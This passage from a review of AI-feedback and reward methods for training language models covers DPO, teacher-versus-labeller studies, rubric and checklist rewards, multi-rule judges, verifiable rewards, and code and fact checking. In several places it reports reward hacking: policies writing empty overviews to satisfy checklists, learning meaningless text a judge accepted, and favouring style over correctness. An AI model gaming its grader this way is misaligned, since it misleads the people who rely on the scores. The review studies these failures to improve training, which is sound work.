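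Zephyr scored 7.34 out of 10 on MT-Bench, a set of two-turn questions that GPT-4 grades. Llama 2 Chat, a model ten times larger that Meta had trained on human feedback, scored 6.86. On AlpacaEval, which measures the win rate against an older OpenAI model on 805 instructions, Zephyr came slightly behind, with 90.6% to Llama's 92.7%. Tunstall and colleagues also ran shorter versions of the training to see what each stage contributed:

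| Training of Mistral 7B | MT-Bench | AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation of GPT-3.5 dialogues | 6.64 | 85.7% |
| The same, then imitation of the top-rated UltraFeedback responses | 6.19 | 78.5% |
| The same, then DPO on UltraFeedback pairs | 7.00 | 86.1% |
| DPO without any imitation first | 4.76 | 30.8% |

Tunstall and colleagues describe DPO as giving a large increase on both MT-Bench and AlpacaEval, but the AlpacaEval increase is 0.4 points, with a standard error of about 1.2. The MT-Bench gain is more convincing. However, GPT-4 graded both tests, and Tunstall and colleagues warn that it favours long answers and models trained on its own output. These models are all obsolete now, but the recipe stayed in use and the argument about why it worked continued.

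### The stronger-teacher objection

Zephyr's demonstrations came from GPT-3.5 and its preference labels from GPT-4, a much better model. Perhaps the preference stage helped only because it was the first stage to train the policy on GPT-4's output. If so, a developer could skip the labels and have GPT-4 write the demonstrations.

Sharma, Keh and colleagues (2024), in *A Critical Evaluation of AI Feedback for Aligning Large Language Models*, tested this on about 46,000 single-turn prompts that users had sent to ChatGPT. They compared two ways of using the prompts to train a base model. The first trained it to imitate a teacher model's responses to all of them. The second trained it to imitate the teacher on 10% of the prompts and used DPO with AI labels on the other 90%. Each preference pair contained one response from the teacher and one from the policy, because this worked better than using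 two from the policy. The teacher was GPT-3.5, GPT-4 or Claude, and the labeller was GPT-4 or Claude. The base models came from the Llama, Mistral, Yi and DeepSeek families.

When GPT-3.5 was the teacher, AI feedback raised the AlpacaEval win rate by more than ten points for most base models. But training on GPT-4's responses alone matched or beat that result for every base model, and training on Claude's responses alone did the same when Claude was the labeller. When the same model was both teacher and labeller, the preference stage added little or nothing. Sharma and colleagues concluded that the published gains of open models came almost entirely from pairing a weak teacher with a strong labeller.

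Sharma and colleagues' explanation is that preference training can only reweight what the reference policy already writes. Suppose the reference policy is 100,000 times less likely to write an excellent response than a mediocre one. At β = 0.1, the excellent response needs a reward advantage of about 1.15 to become equally likely (0.1 × log 100,000). A perfect reward might provide that advantage, but a learned reward is trained on very few such responses because the policy almost never produces them, and lowering β further only increases the effect of the reward's errors. Sharma and colleagues simulated this with 100 possible responses. The teacher's typical response ranked around the 80th percentile and the policy's around the 40th. Preference training improved the policy, but imitating the teacher improved it more.

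In the simulation, the labelled pairs come only from the weak policy, whereas every pair in the main experiment included a teacher's response. The simulation therefore explains the failure with a weak teacher better than the failure with a strong one.

Sharma and colleagues used GPT-4, their labeller, to judge the final test with the same prompt. They reasoned that this should favour AI feedback, which makes their negative result more striking. But if judges favour text that resembles their own, as Tunstall and colleagues warned, the test also favoured policies trained to imitate GPT-4. Nobody knows which advantage was larger, and the study used no human raters.

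Sharma and colleagues limit their claim to AI feedback. People find it easier to compare two answers than to write a good one, so the demonstrations they write are often worse than the answers they would prefer, and their comparisons add something that the demonstrations lack. For a language model, comparing two answers can take more work than writing one, because it has to read both in full.

*Understanding Reinforcement Learning for Model Training, and future directions with GRAPE* (2025), a review, still presents the objection as valid. Several results count against the objection, but none refutes it cleanly. Lee and colleagues improved summaries with a labeller no larger than the policy, although their starting policy had been trained to imitate Reddit users, and the labeller could perhaps have written better demonstrations. In the Zephyr experiments, more imitation made the policy worse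 while DPO on the same dataset made it better, although the top-rated responses in that dataset came from many models, not only GPT-4. *Aligning Large Language Models from Self-Reference AI Feedback with one General Principle* (2024) reports benchmark gains from labels by a 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 model, which first wrote its own answer and then used it as a reference for criticising the candidates. The more serious challenge came from developers who had already trained their models to imitate the best teacher available to them.

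### Preference pairs in an open recipe

The Allen Institute for AI is one of the few developers that publish their models with the training data, so others can study the effect of AI preference data in a full-scale training recipe. Its Olmo 3 model, like its predecessor Tülu 3, is trained first by imitation, then with DPO, and then with reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers.

*Olmo 3* (2025) reports that, by the DPO stage, further fine-tuning on the written reasoning of Qwen3 32B, a strong open model, made the reasoning version of Olmo 3 worse. The developers then used the same responses as the winners in preference pairs, with deliberately poor responses as the losers, and the model improved. Text from a stronger model was therefore more useful in comparisons than as demonstrations, which is close to the opposite of what Sharma and colleagues saw.

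*The Delta Learning Hypothesis* (Geng and colleagues, 2025) proposes that the difference between the two responses in a preference pair matters more than the quality of either. A policy trained with DPO could therefore learn from the contrast even if it already writes better than both. Geng and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter policy with an existing recipe, but used no model above 3 billion parameters to write or label the responses, and report little loss in performance. A gap between a weak teacher and a strong labeller can't explain that result, since there was no strong labeller.

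However, the result also raises doubts about how much the labeller contributes. In the pure form of this method, no model evaluates the responses. The method counts the larger model's response as the winner because larger models usually write better ones. If that works as well as using GPT-4's verdicts, much of the benefit of AI feedback may come from the contrast between a stronger and a weaker response, and little from the labeller's judgment.

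Olmo 3's data allows a partial test because it contains both kinds of pair. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) describes 125,000 pairs labelled by model size, with Qwen3 32B's response preferred to Qwen3 0.6B's, and another 125,000 in which GPT-4.1 picked the winner and loser from the output of 23 open models. DPO more than doubled the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3's rate of sycophantic agreement with users. Training only on the GPT-4.1 pairs produced less sycophantic agreement than training only on the size-labelled pairs. GPT-4.1's judgements of the responses therefore affected the trained model's behaviour, at least on this trait. The comparison doesn't show which half of the data improves answer quality more.

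The size rule also seems to need varied data, since a size gap alone evidently doesn't guarantee useful training data. *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis* (2026) compares a mixed preference dataset, built for a small Olmo 2 model, with datasets that each use a single pair of models. On Qwen2 1.5B, the mixed data raised the average score over seven benchmarks by 3.2 points, with the largest gain (9.2 points) on a test of instruction following. The single-pair datasets raised the average by half a point on average, and the pairing used in Olmo 3's data, Qwen3 32B with Qwen3 0.6B, raised it by 0.2 points. These benchmarks mostly test knowledge, mathematics and code, so they could miss improvements in tone or clarity.

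### From criteria to a reward

A labeller giving a single overall score has to decide what matters in each response, whereas a rubric lists the criteria for each prompt in advance. *Rubrics as Rewards* (Gunjal, Wang and colleagues, 2025), a paper from Scale AI, describes a version of the rubric approach for medicine and science.

The first step is writing the criteria, which an expert would ideally do. *Expert-Guided Rubrics as Dense Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning in Non-Verifiable Domains* (Bansal, Amer and colleagues, 2026) relies on subject-matter experts. Gunjal and colleagues needed rubrics for about 40,000 prompts, so they gave a language model each question with a reference answer and had it write the criteria. A rubric averages seven or eight criteria, each labelled essential, important, optional or pitfall (a mistake to avoid).

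One of their examples is a question about how much sodium bicarbonate to give in the first four hours to a 65 kg patient whose blood is dangerously acidic. The textbook formula gives 780 milliequivalents, but the reference answer is about 150 at first, because rapid correction is risky. The essential criteria are the correct formula and the safe dose. The important ones are the reason for a partial correction, the calculation steps and the use of the patient's data. An optional criterion is interpreting one blood value, and the pitfall is failing to warn about overcorrection.

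Next the labeller grades a response. In the explicit version it checks each criterion separately and answers yes or no, and the program combines the answers:

$$r(x,y) = \frac{\sum_{j} w_j\, c_j(x,y)}{\sum_{j} w_j}$$

Here $c_j$ is 1 if the response meets criterion $j$ and 0 if it doesn't, and $w_j$ is the criterion's weight: 1.0 for essential criteria, 0.7 for important ones, 0.3 for optional ones and 0.9 for avoiding a pitfall. In the bicarbonate example the weights add up to 5.3. Suppose a response applies the formula, shows its steps, uses the patient's data and interprets the blood value, but then makes the dangerous recommendation to give all 780 units at once. If the labeller passes it on those four criteria, it earns 1.0 + 0.7 + 0.7 + 0.3 = 2.7, for a reward of 0.51, about half the maximum.

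The implicit version uses no fixed weights. The labeller sees the whole rubric and gives the response one score from 1 to 10, which the program rescales to between 0 and 1. This is direct scoring with a rubric added to the prompt. It is somewhat less transparent, because nobody can see how the labeller weighed the criteria, but the labeller can let a serious error, such as a wrong dose, outweigh the criteria the response meets.

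Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a reinforcement-learning algorithm that needs no second network to predict the reward, then uses the reward to train the policy. The policy generates 16 responses to each prompt, and GRPO raises the probability of those that score above the group's average and lowers the probability of the rest. The half marks in the example therefore do harm only when the other responses in the group score even lower on average, which is most likely early in training.

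### Medicine and science

Gunjal and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B this way, with GPT-4o mini as the labeller. They tested medical answers on HealthBench, a set of 5,000 clinical conversations for which physicians wrote the rubrics. The implicit version beat direct scoring without a rubric by up to 31%. The explicit version did somewhat worse than the implicit one. A fixed list of generic criteria, such as whether the response is concise and correct, did worse than rubrics written for each prompt.

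A smaller experiment, with about 3,500 training prompts and 1,000 test prompts from HealthBench, separates the ingredients:

| Training signal | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| Imitation of expert answers | 20.4% |
| Labeller's score, no rubric | 23.9% |
| Labeller's score, with the reference answer in view | 31.7% |
| Rubric a model wrote without the reference answer | 32.0% |
| Rubric people wrote | 34.8% |
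| Rubric a model wrote from the reference answer | 35.9% |

Showing the labeller a reference answer raised the score by about eight points, as did giving it a rubric. Doing both raised it by twelve. The gap between rubrics written by people and rubrics written by a model is too small to rank them, because a run with apparently the same set-up as the best row scored 37.2% elsewhere in the study. For the same reason, a 0.3-point lead over the reference answer does not support Gunjal and colleagues' claim that even the weakest rubric significantly surpasses it.

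Details of the rubric had little effect. Removing the importance labels raised the score slightly, to 38.8%, and removing the pitfalls made no difference. Gunjal and colleagues suspect that a model writing a rubric can't easily predict the mistakes another model will make. Rubrics helped weak labellers most. When a 7-billion-parameter labeller replaced GPT-4o mini, a rubric raised the trained policy's score by 4.7 points, almost to the level of policies trained with much larger labellers.

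The imitation row is relevant to the stronger-teacher objection because copying expert answers did worse than every form of feedback. But HealthBench answers are also graded by rubric, and GPT-4o mini was both the labeller in training and the grader in the test. A policy that had learned which phrases lead GPT-4o mini to mark a rubric item as met would score well in both. No physicians compared the finished policies' answers.

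The science results offer a more independent check, because GPQA-Diamond is a multiple-choice test of graduate-level science with known answers. The gain over direct scoring there was 7% in relative terms, as a rise from 30% to about 32% would be. The policy did improve, but by far less than in medicine, where a rubric-based grader scored the answers. The two figures come from different subjects and training sets, so the grader accounts for at most part of the gap.

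When only some questions have checkable answers, developers can combine the two kinds of reward. The survey *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026) describes work in which the combination beat either kind alone. Creative writing is harder to break down into criteria than medicine, since a story can meet every criterion on a list and still be dull. RLMR, a creative writing method cited in *Rubric Curriculum RL* (2026), also mixes several rewards.

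### Checklists for everyday instructions

Viswanathan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models*, applied the same idea to ordinary user requests. They had no reference answers, so they based the criteria on ways a response could fail. Four small models, from 0.5 to 7 billion parameters, wrote responses of varying quality to each instruction. Qwen2.5-72B then read these and wrote a checklist of possible failures as yes-or-no questions, each with an importance weight from 0 to 100. In a blind comparison on 50 instructions, these checklists were better than ones written from the instruction alone in 56% of cases and worse in 38%.

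The 72B model scored each response from 0 to 100 on each question 25 times, and Viswanathan and colleagues averaged the scores to reduce randomness. Language models are poor at questions such as whether a text contains the letter R three times, so for these the 72B model also wrote a small program, whose result counted as much as the model's own score. The final score was a weighted average over the questions. For DPO, Viswanathan and colleagues used only the 40% of response pairs whose scores differed most on at least one question.

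In the first attempts, some policies stopped answering requests and instead wrote a high-level overview of what an answer would contain, apparently because an overview can touch every item on a checklist. Checklist scores rose even though these responses were useless. To prevent this, Viswanathan and colleagues added to every checklist a maximum-weight requirement that the response address the request directly, contain no off-topic material, and suit its context.

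The table shows two of the five benchmarks, for policies that all started from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. IFEval tests requirements such as length and format, and a program scores the responses. In InFoBench, a language model checks each response against a list of requirements, which is similar to grading with a rubric.

| Further training | IFEval | InFoBench |
|---|---|---|
| None | 77.3 | 78.1 |
| Imitation of the 72B model | 69.8 | 73.5 |
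| 72B labels, one overall score | 75.2 | 76.1 |
| 72B labels, UltraFeedback's four aspects | 74.6 | 80.0 |
| Labels from a specialised reward model (ArmoRM) | 76.0 | 83.5 |
| 72B labels with checklists | 78.6 | 84.1 |

The same 72B model served as teacher and labeller here, a condition in which Sharma and colleagues found that preference training added nothing. In this case, imitating the teacher clearly made the policy worse, while checklist feedback improved it. The starting policy helps explain the difference. Sharma and colleagues began with base models that had never learned to follow instructions, while this policy, like Olmo 3, had already been through extensive instruction training. Imitating a strong teacher seems to work better early in training, and learning from comparisons seems to work better later. Label quality also matters, because training on single overall scores from the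 same labeller made the policy worse on both tests.

UltraFeedback's four aspects and the ArmoRM reward model both raised the rubric-like InFoBench score but lowered the independent IFEval score, so a developer who looked only at InFoBench would have considered both successful. The checklists gained six points on InFoBench but only about one on IFEval. They were the only method that improved scores on all five benchmarks, though the Skywork reward model beat them by a wide margin on AlpacaEval.

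### Long lists of principles

Companies' guidelines for how their assistants should behave contain dozens of rules, many more than a rubric of seven or eight items, and a labeller might have to apply all of them. In *Aligning Judge Models to Be Logically Consistent Multi-Rule Interpreters*, Liao, Nadeem and colleagues at Princeton (2026) found that models' verdicts change when they apply many rules together instead of one at a time. The team used 500 exchanges between users and assistants and 57 simplified rules from OpenAI's Model Spec. Six recent models, including Claude Haiku 5.5 and GPT-5.6 Luna, judged each exchange against every rule separately and then against the whole list at once.

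In one exchange, a parent asks whether melatonin is safe for a ten-year-old, and the assistant calls it generally safe and suggests trying it for a few weeks. Claude Haiku 5.5 found a violation when it saw only the rule against giving regulated advice, but none when it saw all 57 rules. In another example, an assistant urges a user who feels "a bit buzzed" to drive in place of a drunker friend. GPT-OSS-120B judged this to be encouraging illegal behaviour when it saw the single rule, but encouraging safe behaviour when it saw the full list.

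Depending on the model, between 65% and 79% of the rules showed a statistically significant shift, almost always toward leniency. Many of the largest shifts were in rules about style, such as being concise, warm or creative. Others were in rules that OpenAI ranks highest, including the rule that an assistant must stay within an agreed scope of autonomy.

Liao and colleagues also measured how often a model's verdict on a whole list contradicted its separate verdicts. This happened in roughly 10–30% of exchanges with two rules and 40–80% with all 57. Some of this increase comes from checking more rules, because a single separate "yes" is enough to create a contradiction. If a model wrongly reported a violation in 1% of separate checks, 57 checks would produce at least one false alarm in 44% of exchanges. The rule-by-rule comparison doesn't have this problem, so it is better evidence for leniency.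 Neither measurement establishes which verdict is right, since the rules have no official answers. A model checking one rule alone may report violations too readily.

The labeller's leniency harms training mainly because it varies from rule to rule. Equal leniency on every rule would do little harm, because reward models and GRPO use only differences between responses to the same prompt, so a constant shift cancels out. Suppose one response breaks a rule meant to be absolute, by exceeding the agreed scope of autonomy, but reads slightly better than another that follows the rule. If the labeller overlooks the violation, the first response gets the higher reward, and training makes it more probable.

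Constitutional AI avoids the problem by drawing one principle at random for each pair, but it never weighs principles against each other. The explicit form of rubric grading also avoids it, but needs a separate check for every rule. Liao and colleagues did not train any policies on the lenient verdicts, so it is unknown how much the leniency affects a finished model. In Gunjal and colleagues' experiments, putting the whole rubric in one prompt produced better policies than grading each criterion separately, which suggests that the problem is tolerable with seven or eight criteria, though it may not be with 57.

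Requiring models to judge every rule before giving an overall verdict reduced contradictions for three of the six models but increased them for two. Training worked better. Liao and colleagues used GRPO to reward Gemma 4 31B for overall verdicts that matched its separate ones, and contradictions on new exchanges fell from 71% to 37.5%. It also helped to rewrite the rules with an automated procedure, which produced two revised lists that both stated explicitly which rules take precedence and when exceptions apply. These lists resolved the contradiction in 18% and 21% of exchanges and introduced a new one in 4%. A simpler option for a developer with a few rules that must never be broken is to check those separately and use a joint score for the rest.

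## Tasks with right answers: mathematics, code, facts and translation

A labeller comparing two summaries can check both against the original text, but when it compares two solutions to an equation, it has only the question. Unless it can solve the equation or check the working, it has to judge the solutions by how they look, and a wrong solution can look very good. If the labeller prefers neat layout and confident explanation often enough, the policy learns to produce them whether or not the solution is right.

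### Preferred but less often correct

*HRLAIF* is the clearest early case because its human evaluation recorded correctness separately from preference. The team, at Tencent, started from a 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 model with extra training in Chinese and English. They collected 18,500 prompts, 55% of them Chinese, with nine responses to each from the model being trained and other models. GPT-3.5 labelled the responses, reasoning in writing before scoring and judging each pair in both orders. This was a careful version of the basic method, although the models are now obsolete.

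Human evaluators then checked 500 labelled pairs in each main category. The table shows how often they agreed with the labels, excluding ties, so guessing would score about 50%.

| Category | Basic AI labels | With answer checks |
|---|---|---|
| Open questions | 78.1% | 78.1% |
| Reasoning, reading comprehension, summaries | 56.6% | 56.6% |
| Mathematics | 55.6% | 80.0% |
| Multiple choice | 48.1% | 82.2% |

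On mathematics the basic labels were little better than chance, and on multiple-choice questions they were slightly worse. The labeller tended to choose the more detailed and stylish response. The team suggest this happened because GPT-3.5 could not answer all the questions correctly and did not reliably follow the intended procedure, which was to solve the problem first, then assess each response, then score.

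About 20 annotators judged the trained policies on 240 Chinese prompts, 20 in each of 12 categories, without knowing which model had written each response. They chose the better of two responses and also marked each one as satisfactory or not. A satisfactory response had to be honest, harmless and helpful.

| Policy | Satisfactory | Win ratio over starting policy |
|---|---|---|
| Starting policy | 62.9% | 50% |
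| Basic AI feedback, early in training | 62.5% | 51.5% |
| Basic AI feedback, middle | 58.3% | 58.1% |
| Basic AI feedback, late | 54.6% | 54.4% |
| With answer checks, middle | 65.0% | 56.9% |

Halfway through training, annotators preferred the policy trained on basic feedback to the starting policy 58% of the time, but fewer of its responses were satisfactory. Annotators sometimes preferred a response for its style alone. Every policy answered that a $25 haircut with a 15% tip costs $28.75, but annotators preferred the trained policies' responses, which also showed the multiplication. When asked for the next line of a classical Chinese poem, the starting policy gave only the line, while the policy trained on basic feedback added a long commentary that described the poem inaccurately. In mathematics, annotators preferred the trained policy's responses 57.5% of the time, although the share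 of satisfactory responses stayed at 25%.

To fix this, the team gave the labeller the standard answers to the mathematics and multiple-choice prompts. The labeller first extracts each response's final answer and compares it with the standard one. Every correct response ranks above every incorrect one, whatever their style. The labeller then compares the correct responses' reasoning step by step. Pairs of incorrect responses count as ties and are not used to train the reward model, because the team did not trust the labeller to rank wrong answers. Labelling all nine responses to a prompt this way cost ¥0.35, compared with ¥0.32 for the basic method and ¥6.3 for people to label a single pair.

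The final policy's gain over its starting point, from 62.9% to 65.0%, is five responses out of 240 and could easily be chance. The evidence that basic labels do harm is stronger. With them, the number of satisfactory responses fell steadily during training, eventually by 20. The average score on four standard benchmarks of knowledge, mathematics and code also fell, from 47.3 to 39.4 after 360 training steps, whereas with answer checks it was still 47.3. The policy trained with answer checks also received about 1,000 extra safety examples, but a run without them did as well on the benchmarks. Even with the checks, scores fell if training went on long enough.

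Better mathematics labels did not improve performance in mathematics. On grade-school problems, the policy trained on basic labels improved somewhat, but the one trained with answer checks did not. The checks seem to have preserved abilities the policy already had.

### Why mathematics moved to programmatic checks

A developer who has the standard answer may not need a labeller. A program can extract the final answer from a response, compare it with the standard one, and award 1 for a match and 0 otherwise. Developers call this reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. The name comes from the Tülu 3 recipe, and the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 made the approach popular in 2025. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) reviews 58 studies of the errors that such checkers and model-based alternatives make. It lists the approach's attractions as low cost, no human annotation and a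 widespread belief that the reward is hard to game.

A short calculation shows how much accuracy matters. Let $\rho^+$ be the share of wrong responses that a checker accepts and $\rho^-$ the share of right responses that it rejects. A wrong response then earns $\rho^+$ on average and a right one earns $1-\rho^-$. Algorithms such as GRPO compare responses to the same prompt, so what counts is the difference:

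$$J = 1 - \rho^+ - \rho^-$$

A checker's $J$ is the share of right answers it accepts minus the share of wrong answers it accepts, so a perfect checker has $J = 1$. At $J = 0$ the policy has nothing to learn from, and below zero it is trained towards wrong answers. On one set of 500 competition problems, a rule-based program rejected 10.4% of right answers and accepted no wrong ones, which gives $J \approx 0.90$. A language-model judge rejected 16.2% of right answers and accepted 33.6% of wrong ones, which gives $J \approx 0.50$. With preference pairs, if a labeller picks the wrong response at random with probability $e$, the signal is multiplied by $1-2e$. For mathematics in *HRLAIF*, that factor is about 0.11 with basic labels and 0.60 with answer checks.

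The calculation assumes that errors depend only on whether the response is right. As in the film-review experiment, a policy can tolerate a good deal of such noise. In one experiment that Gupta and Joshi cite, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model rose from 4.8% to 72.0% on the same competition problems although the rewards for 40% of the training questions were reversed. With clean rewards it reached 75.9%. (A Llama model collapsed at 30%, so the tolerance is far from universal.)

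Judges' errors are rarely just random noise. In another study in the survey, policies trained against judges with 81% accuracy or less ended up worse than they started, while judges with at least 92% accuracy improved them. According to the formula, a policy should still learn something from a judge that is right 81% of the time. The most likely reason it doesn't is that many of the judge's mistakes are systematic bias rather than noise.

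### Comparing answers

Programs that check answers make mistakes too, mostly by rejecting correct ones. Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *From Accuracy to Robustness*, tested three widely used checkers on responses to mathematics problems from four training datasets. More than 99% of the answers each checker accepted were correct. But the checkers rejected 14% of correct answers on average, because hand-written rules don't cover every equivalent form, such as "180 minutes" for "3 hours". They rejected 22% of correct answers on the hardest of the four datasets, and one checker rejected more than half of them on a set of general science questions.

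The misses also became more frequent as the models answering the questions improved. Stronger models solve problems with more complicated answers, which can be written in more ways.

Huang and colleagues therefore used a language model to judge only the answers that the program had rejected. The judge was given the standard answer, so it only had to decide whether two expressions meant the same thing. With a judge of 1.5 billion parameters, a policy trained from Qwen2.5-7B averaged 57.3% on six mathematics benchmarks, compared with 55.0% when the program judged alone. On the science questions the gain was 3.6 points. These scores come from the best checkpoints of single runs, but the improvement held across datasets. Training with the judge took about 26% longer.

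A more accurate judge did not always provide a better reward. Huang and colleagues fine-tuned the same small model to check answers, which improved its accuracy on a fixed test set. The policy trained against this judge did hardly better than one trained with the program alone, and it later deteriorated after learning to submit meaningless text that the judge accepted. A different fine-tuned judge, which gave its verdict without written reasoning, remained reliable throughout training.

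How much a model judge adds depends on the form of the answers. Many competition problems have a single number as their answer, which a program can compare fairly easily. *Reasoning over mathematical objects* studies answers that are mathematical expressions or structures, and finds that a strong model judge matters much more as answers become harder to compare.

### Grading proofs

Computers can check proofs written in a formal language. Other proofs still need a judge, because they have no final answer to look up and two correct proofs of the same theorem may share hardly a line. Developers have therefore tried to train better judges. For *DeepSeekMath-V2* (2025), mathematicians scored a sample of proofs as 1 (complete and rigorous), 0.5 (sound, with minor errors or gaps) or 0 (fatally flawed). The developers then used reinforcement learning to train a grader that lists the problems in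 a proof before scoring it, with a higher reward the closer its score came to the expert's. People therefore still label examples, which are used to train the AI labeller.

It is less clear that such graders learn to follow the mathematics. *Scaling Generative Verifiers For Natural Language Mathematical Proof Verification And Selection* (2025) reports that verdicts on proofs varied strongly with the wording of the prompt. Reinforcement learning improved the grader's results considerably, but the study attributes most of the gain to better calibration and to recognising stylistic signs of a bad proof, such as missing justifications. A policy trained against such a grader could presumably learn to add the justifications without correcting the argument.

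Another approach is to make the judge stricter. *AdvancedMathBench* (2026) has a trained grader check each proof eight times and accepts only proofs that pass every check. If each check caught a subtle flaw 30% of the time and the checks were independent, all eight would miss it about 6% of the time ($0.7^8$). But a grader that wrongly rejects 5% of correct proofs on one check would reject about a third of them over eight. Checks by the same model are unlikely to be independent, so the real benefit is probably smaller. Gupta and Joshi cite a finding that nine leading judges are worth about two independent votes because their errors coincide. Even so, the eight-check procedure scored 82.1 on F1, a measure that combines missed and false detections, and clearly beat OpenAI's GPT-5.5 at a high reasoning setting.

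Outperforming a strong model is still easier than matching an expert. *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?* (2026) tested 20 frontier models on expert-graded proofs from the USA Mathematical Olympiad, with errors deliberately inserted. The models' grades fell short of expert-level agreement.

### Code: reading it and running it

Code can be checked with tests, much as a mathematical result can be checked against a standard answer. In *Applying RLAIF for Code Generation with API-usage in Lightweight LLMs*, Dutta, Mahinder and colleagues (2024) used AI feedback because tests were impractical for their task. Each program had to choose the right machine-learning model from more than 925 hosted online, download it and run it, and testing would have repeated this thousands of times during training.

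In one study, researchers fine-tuned GPT-2 Large, an older model with 780 million parameters, and had it write two programs for each instruction. GPT-3.5 answered eight yes-or-no questions about each program, such as whether the syntax was correct and whether every variable was defined. Each program's score was its share of yes answers, and the pair's higher-scoring program became the preferred example for training a reward model. After PPO, 27.9% of the model's programs ran, compared with 23.4% before PPO and 26.9% for a fine-tuned model nine times larger.

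Running without an error is a modest standard, since a program can run and still do the wrong thing. A separate measure of whether the policy called the right model rose only from 73.0% to 73.6%. The feedback apparently taught the policy to avoid slips such as undefined variables, which a labeller can spot by reading the code. Dutta and colleagues did not compare the AI feedback with human labels or with rewards from running the code.

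The survey *Reward Engineering for Software Tasks* (2026) recommends basing the main reward on running the code where that is practical. Preference judgments then cover secondary qualities, and ideally count only once the code works. *Agentic Rubrics as Contextual Verifiers for SWE Agents* (2026) describes a trade-off between running tests and using a judge that only reads the code. Tests need a separate set-up for each problem and can be crude or faulty, while the judge takes few resources to use but may respond to surface features.

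A judge that reads code without running it can approve programs that cannot run. In *Impossible Code, Barely Changed Score*, Fetanat (2026) repeated an evaluation of three versions of a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on 421 programming problems. In the first evaluation, all three versions had written almost no invalid Python. In the repeat, the original version again wrote it in 0.4% of attempts, but the two versions with further training unexpectedly did so in 63% and 67%, mostly because of a surplus or mismatched bracket. A judge ten times larger than these models, given a reference, approved 61% of the invalid programs from one of the damaged versions. With 128 attempts per problem, the judge accepted at least one program from that version on 96% of problems, whereas at least one passed the tests on 28%.

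Part of that gap arose because many of the problems did not state the function name that the tests expected, so correct programs could fail. The accident is evidence about how the judge reads code, not about whether judges are a good source of rewards. One damaged version had learned from a judge and the other from tests, and Fetanat could not establish what had gone wrong. The judge probably assessed the program's general approach and overlooked the bracket.

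A labeller can nonetheless improve on tests if it learns from them first. Shum, Hui and colleagues (2025), in *SWE-RM*, worked with coding agents, which are models that edit and run software over many steps. They trained a 30-billion-parameter scorer on records of agents' work, labelled by whether the finished code passed its tests. The scorer reads a new record and gives the probability of success, using the rescaled probabilities of the tokens "YES" and "NO". In reinforcement learning, they added this score to the result of the tests:

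$$r = \begin{cases} 1 + s & \text{if the code passes} \\ s & \text{if it fails} \\ -0.5 + s & \text{if the agent did not finish} \end{cases}$$

Because $s$ lies between 0 and 1, code that passes never earns less than code that fails. The scorer only ranks attempts with the same outcome, which the tests alone would treat as equal. On SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 real software problems, the agent trained on the combined reward solved 54.8%, compared with 51.8% for tests alone. That gap is only 15 problems, but the combination also came first on four other benchmarks:

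| Reward during training | SWE-bench Live | SWE-bench Multilingual | Multi-SWE-bench Mini | Terminal Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tests and scorer | 22.4 | 35.7 | 20.0 | 32.5 |
| Scorer only | 20.4 | 33.0 | 18.8 | 31.3 |
| Tests only | 20.0 | 33.3 | 18.5 | 30.0 |
| Poorly calibrated scorer only | 12.0 | 21.0 | 10.0 | 15.0 |

The scorer alone did about as well as the tests alone on these four. It helped more early in training, when few attempts pass and the tests give little guidance, but its mistakes held the policy back later. The last row shows the risk of choosing a scorer by how well it picks the best attempt. Shum and colleagues found that two scorers were almost equally good at picking the best of 32 attempts, but training with one of them led to collapse. Training uses every score, while picking the best attempt only requires that it score highest. The scorer that led to collapse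 was both badly calibrated and worse at telling good attempts from bad ones, so the results don't show how much each fault contributed.

None of this shows that an ordinary prompted labeller could replace tests, because this scorer was trained on a large number of test results. Tests can also pass incorrect code. Gupta and Joshi cite an audit in which an automated attacker found such code for 28.5% of the SWE-bench Verified problems it tried.

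A third option is to have a language model write the tests and a computer run them. In *Co-Evolving LLM Coder and Unit Tester via Reinforcement Learning* (2025), a model writes several solutions and several tests, and each solution earns a point for every test it passes. Some tests are wrong, but they rarely favour a wrong solution, so the better solutions usually still earn more points. This may not hold for repairs to larger software projects. In the audit just mentioned, 62% of the tests that a language model wrote to close gaps were defective and rejected the correct solution.

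### Factual accuracy

Factual accuracy is harder to check than mathematics but less subjective than matters of taste. Many statements are either true or false, but a long answer contains dozens of them, and there is seldom a reference answer for it. Two methods from 2023 address this by giving the judge a text to check the statements against.

Roit and colleagues used textual entailment as a reward for summaries. One text entails another if the second must be true whenever the first is. The reward is a classifier's estimate of the probability that the document entails the summary. An invented age or date lowers the score because nothing in the document supports it. The classifier's task is much narrower than that of a labeller asked which summary is better. But the reward doesn't measure anything else that makes a summary good, so a policy could score well by copying a sentence or two from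 the document.

Answers that draw on general knowledge have no source document to check against. Tian and colleagues used a program that splits a response into separate claims and estimates whether each is true, for instance by comparing it with an encyclopedia. If eight of ten claims are judged true, the response scores 0.8. Ranking several responses by this score produces preference pairs without a labeller judging each response as a whole. A policy can again raise its score without getting more facts right, here by making fewer and vaguer claims, so the number of correct claims matters as well as the share.

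More recent methods need no judge when a question has a short reference answer. After the policy has reasoned about the question, the reward is the probability it assigns to the reference answer, which is high if the reasoning leads toward that answer. RLPR, one such method in Gupta and Joshi's survey, scored a randomly chosen correct response to a general question above an incorrect one about 90% of the time, compared with 69% for a model judge and 61% for a rule-based program. The reward is still too low for correct answers worded differently from the reference, and it cannot be used for questions without one.

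### Translation and other languages

A labeller comparing translations has the source text but usually no reference translation, so it has to understand both languages well. The most serious mistakes can be the hardest to see. For example, a translation that drops a "not" may read better than an accurate but stiff one. A labeller fluent in the target language but weak in the source language would be in much the same position as GPT-3.5 with a mathematics problem it could not solve.

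In *HRLAIF*, the reward kept rising while the policy's benchmark results fell, and the same should be possible with automatic quality scores for translation. A higher score after training is therefore weak evidence of better translations until bilingual readers confirm the improvement.

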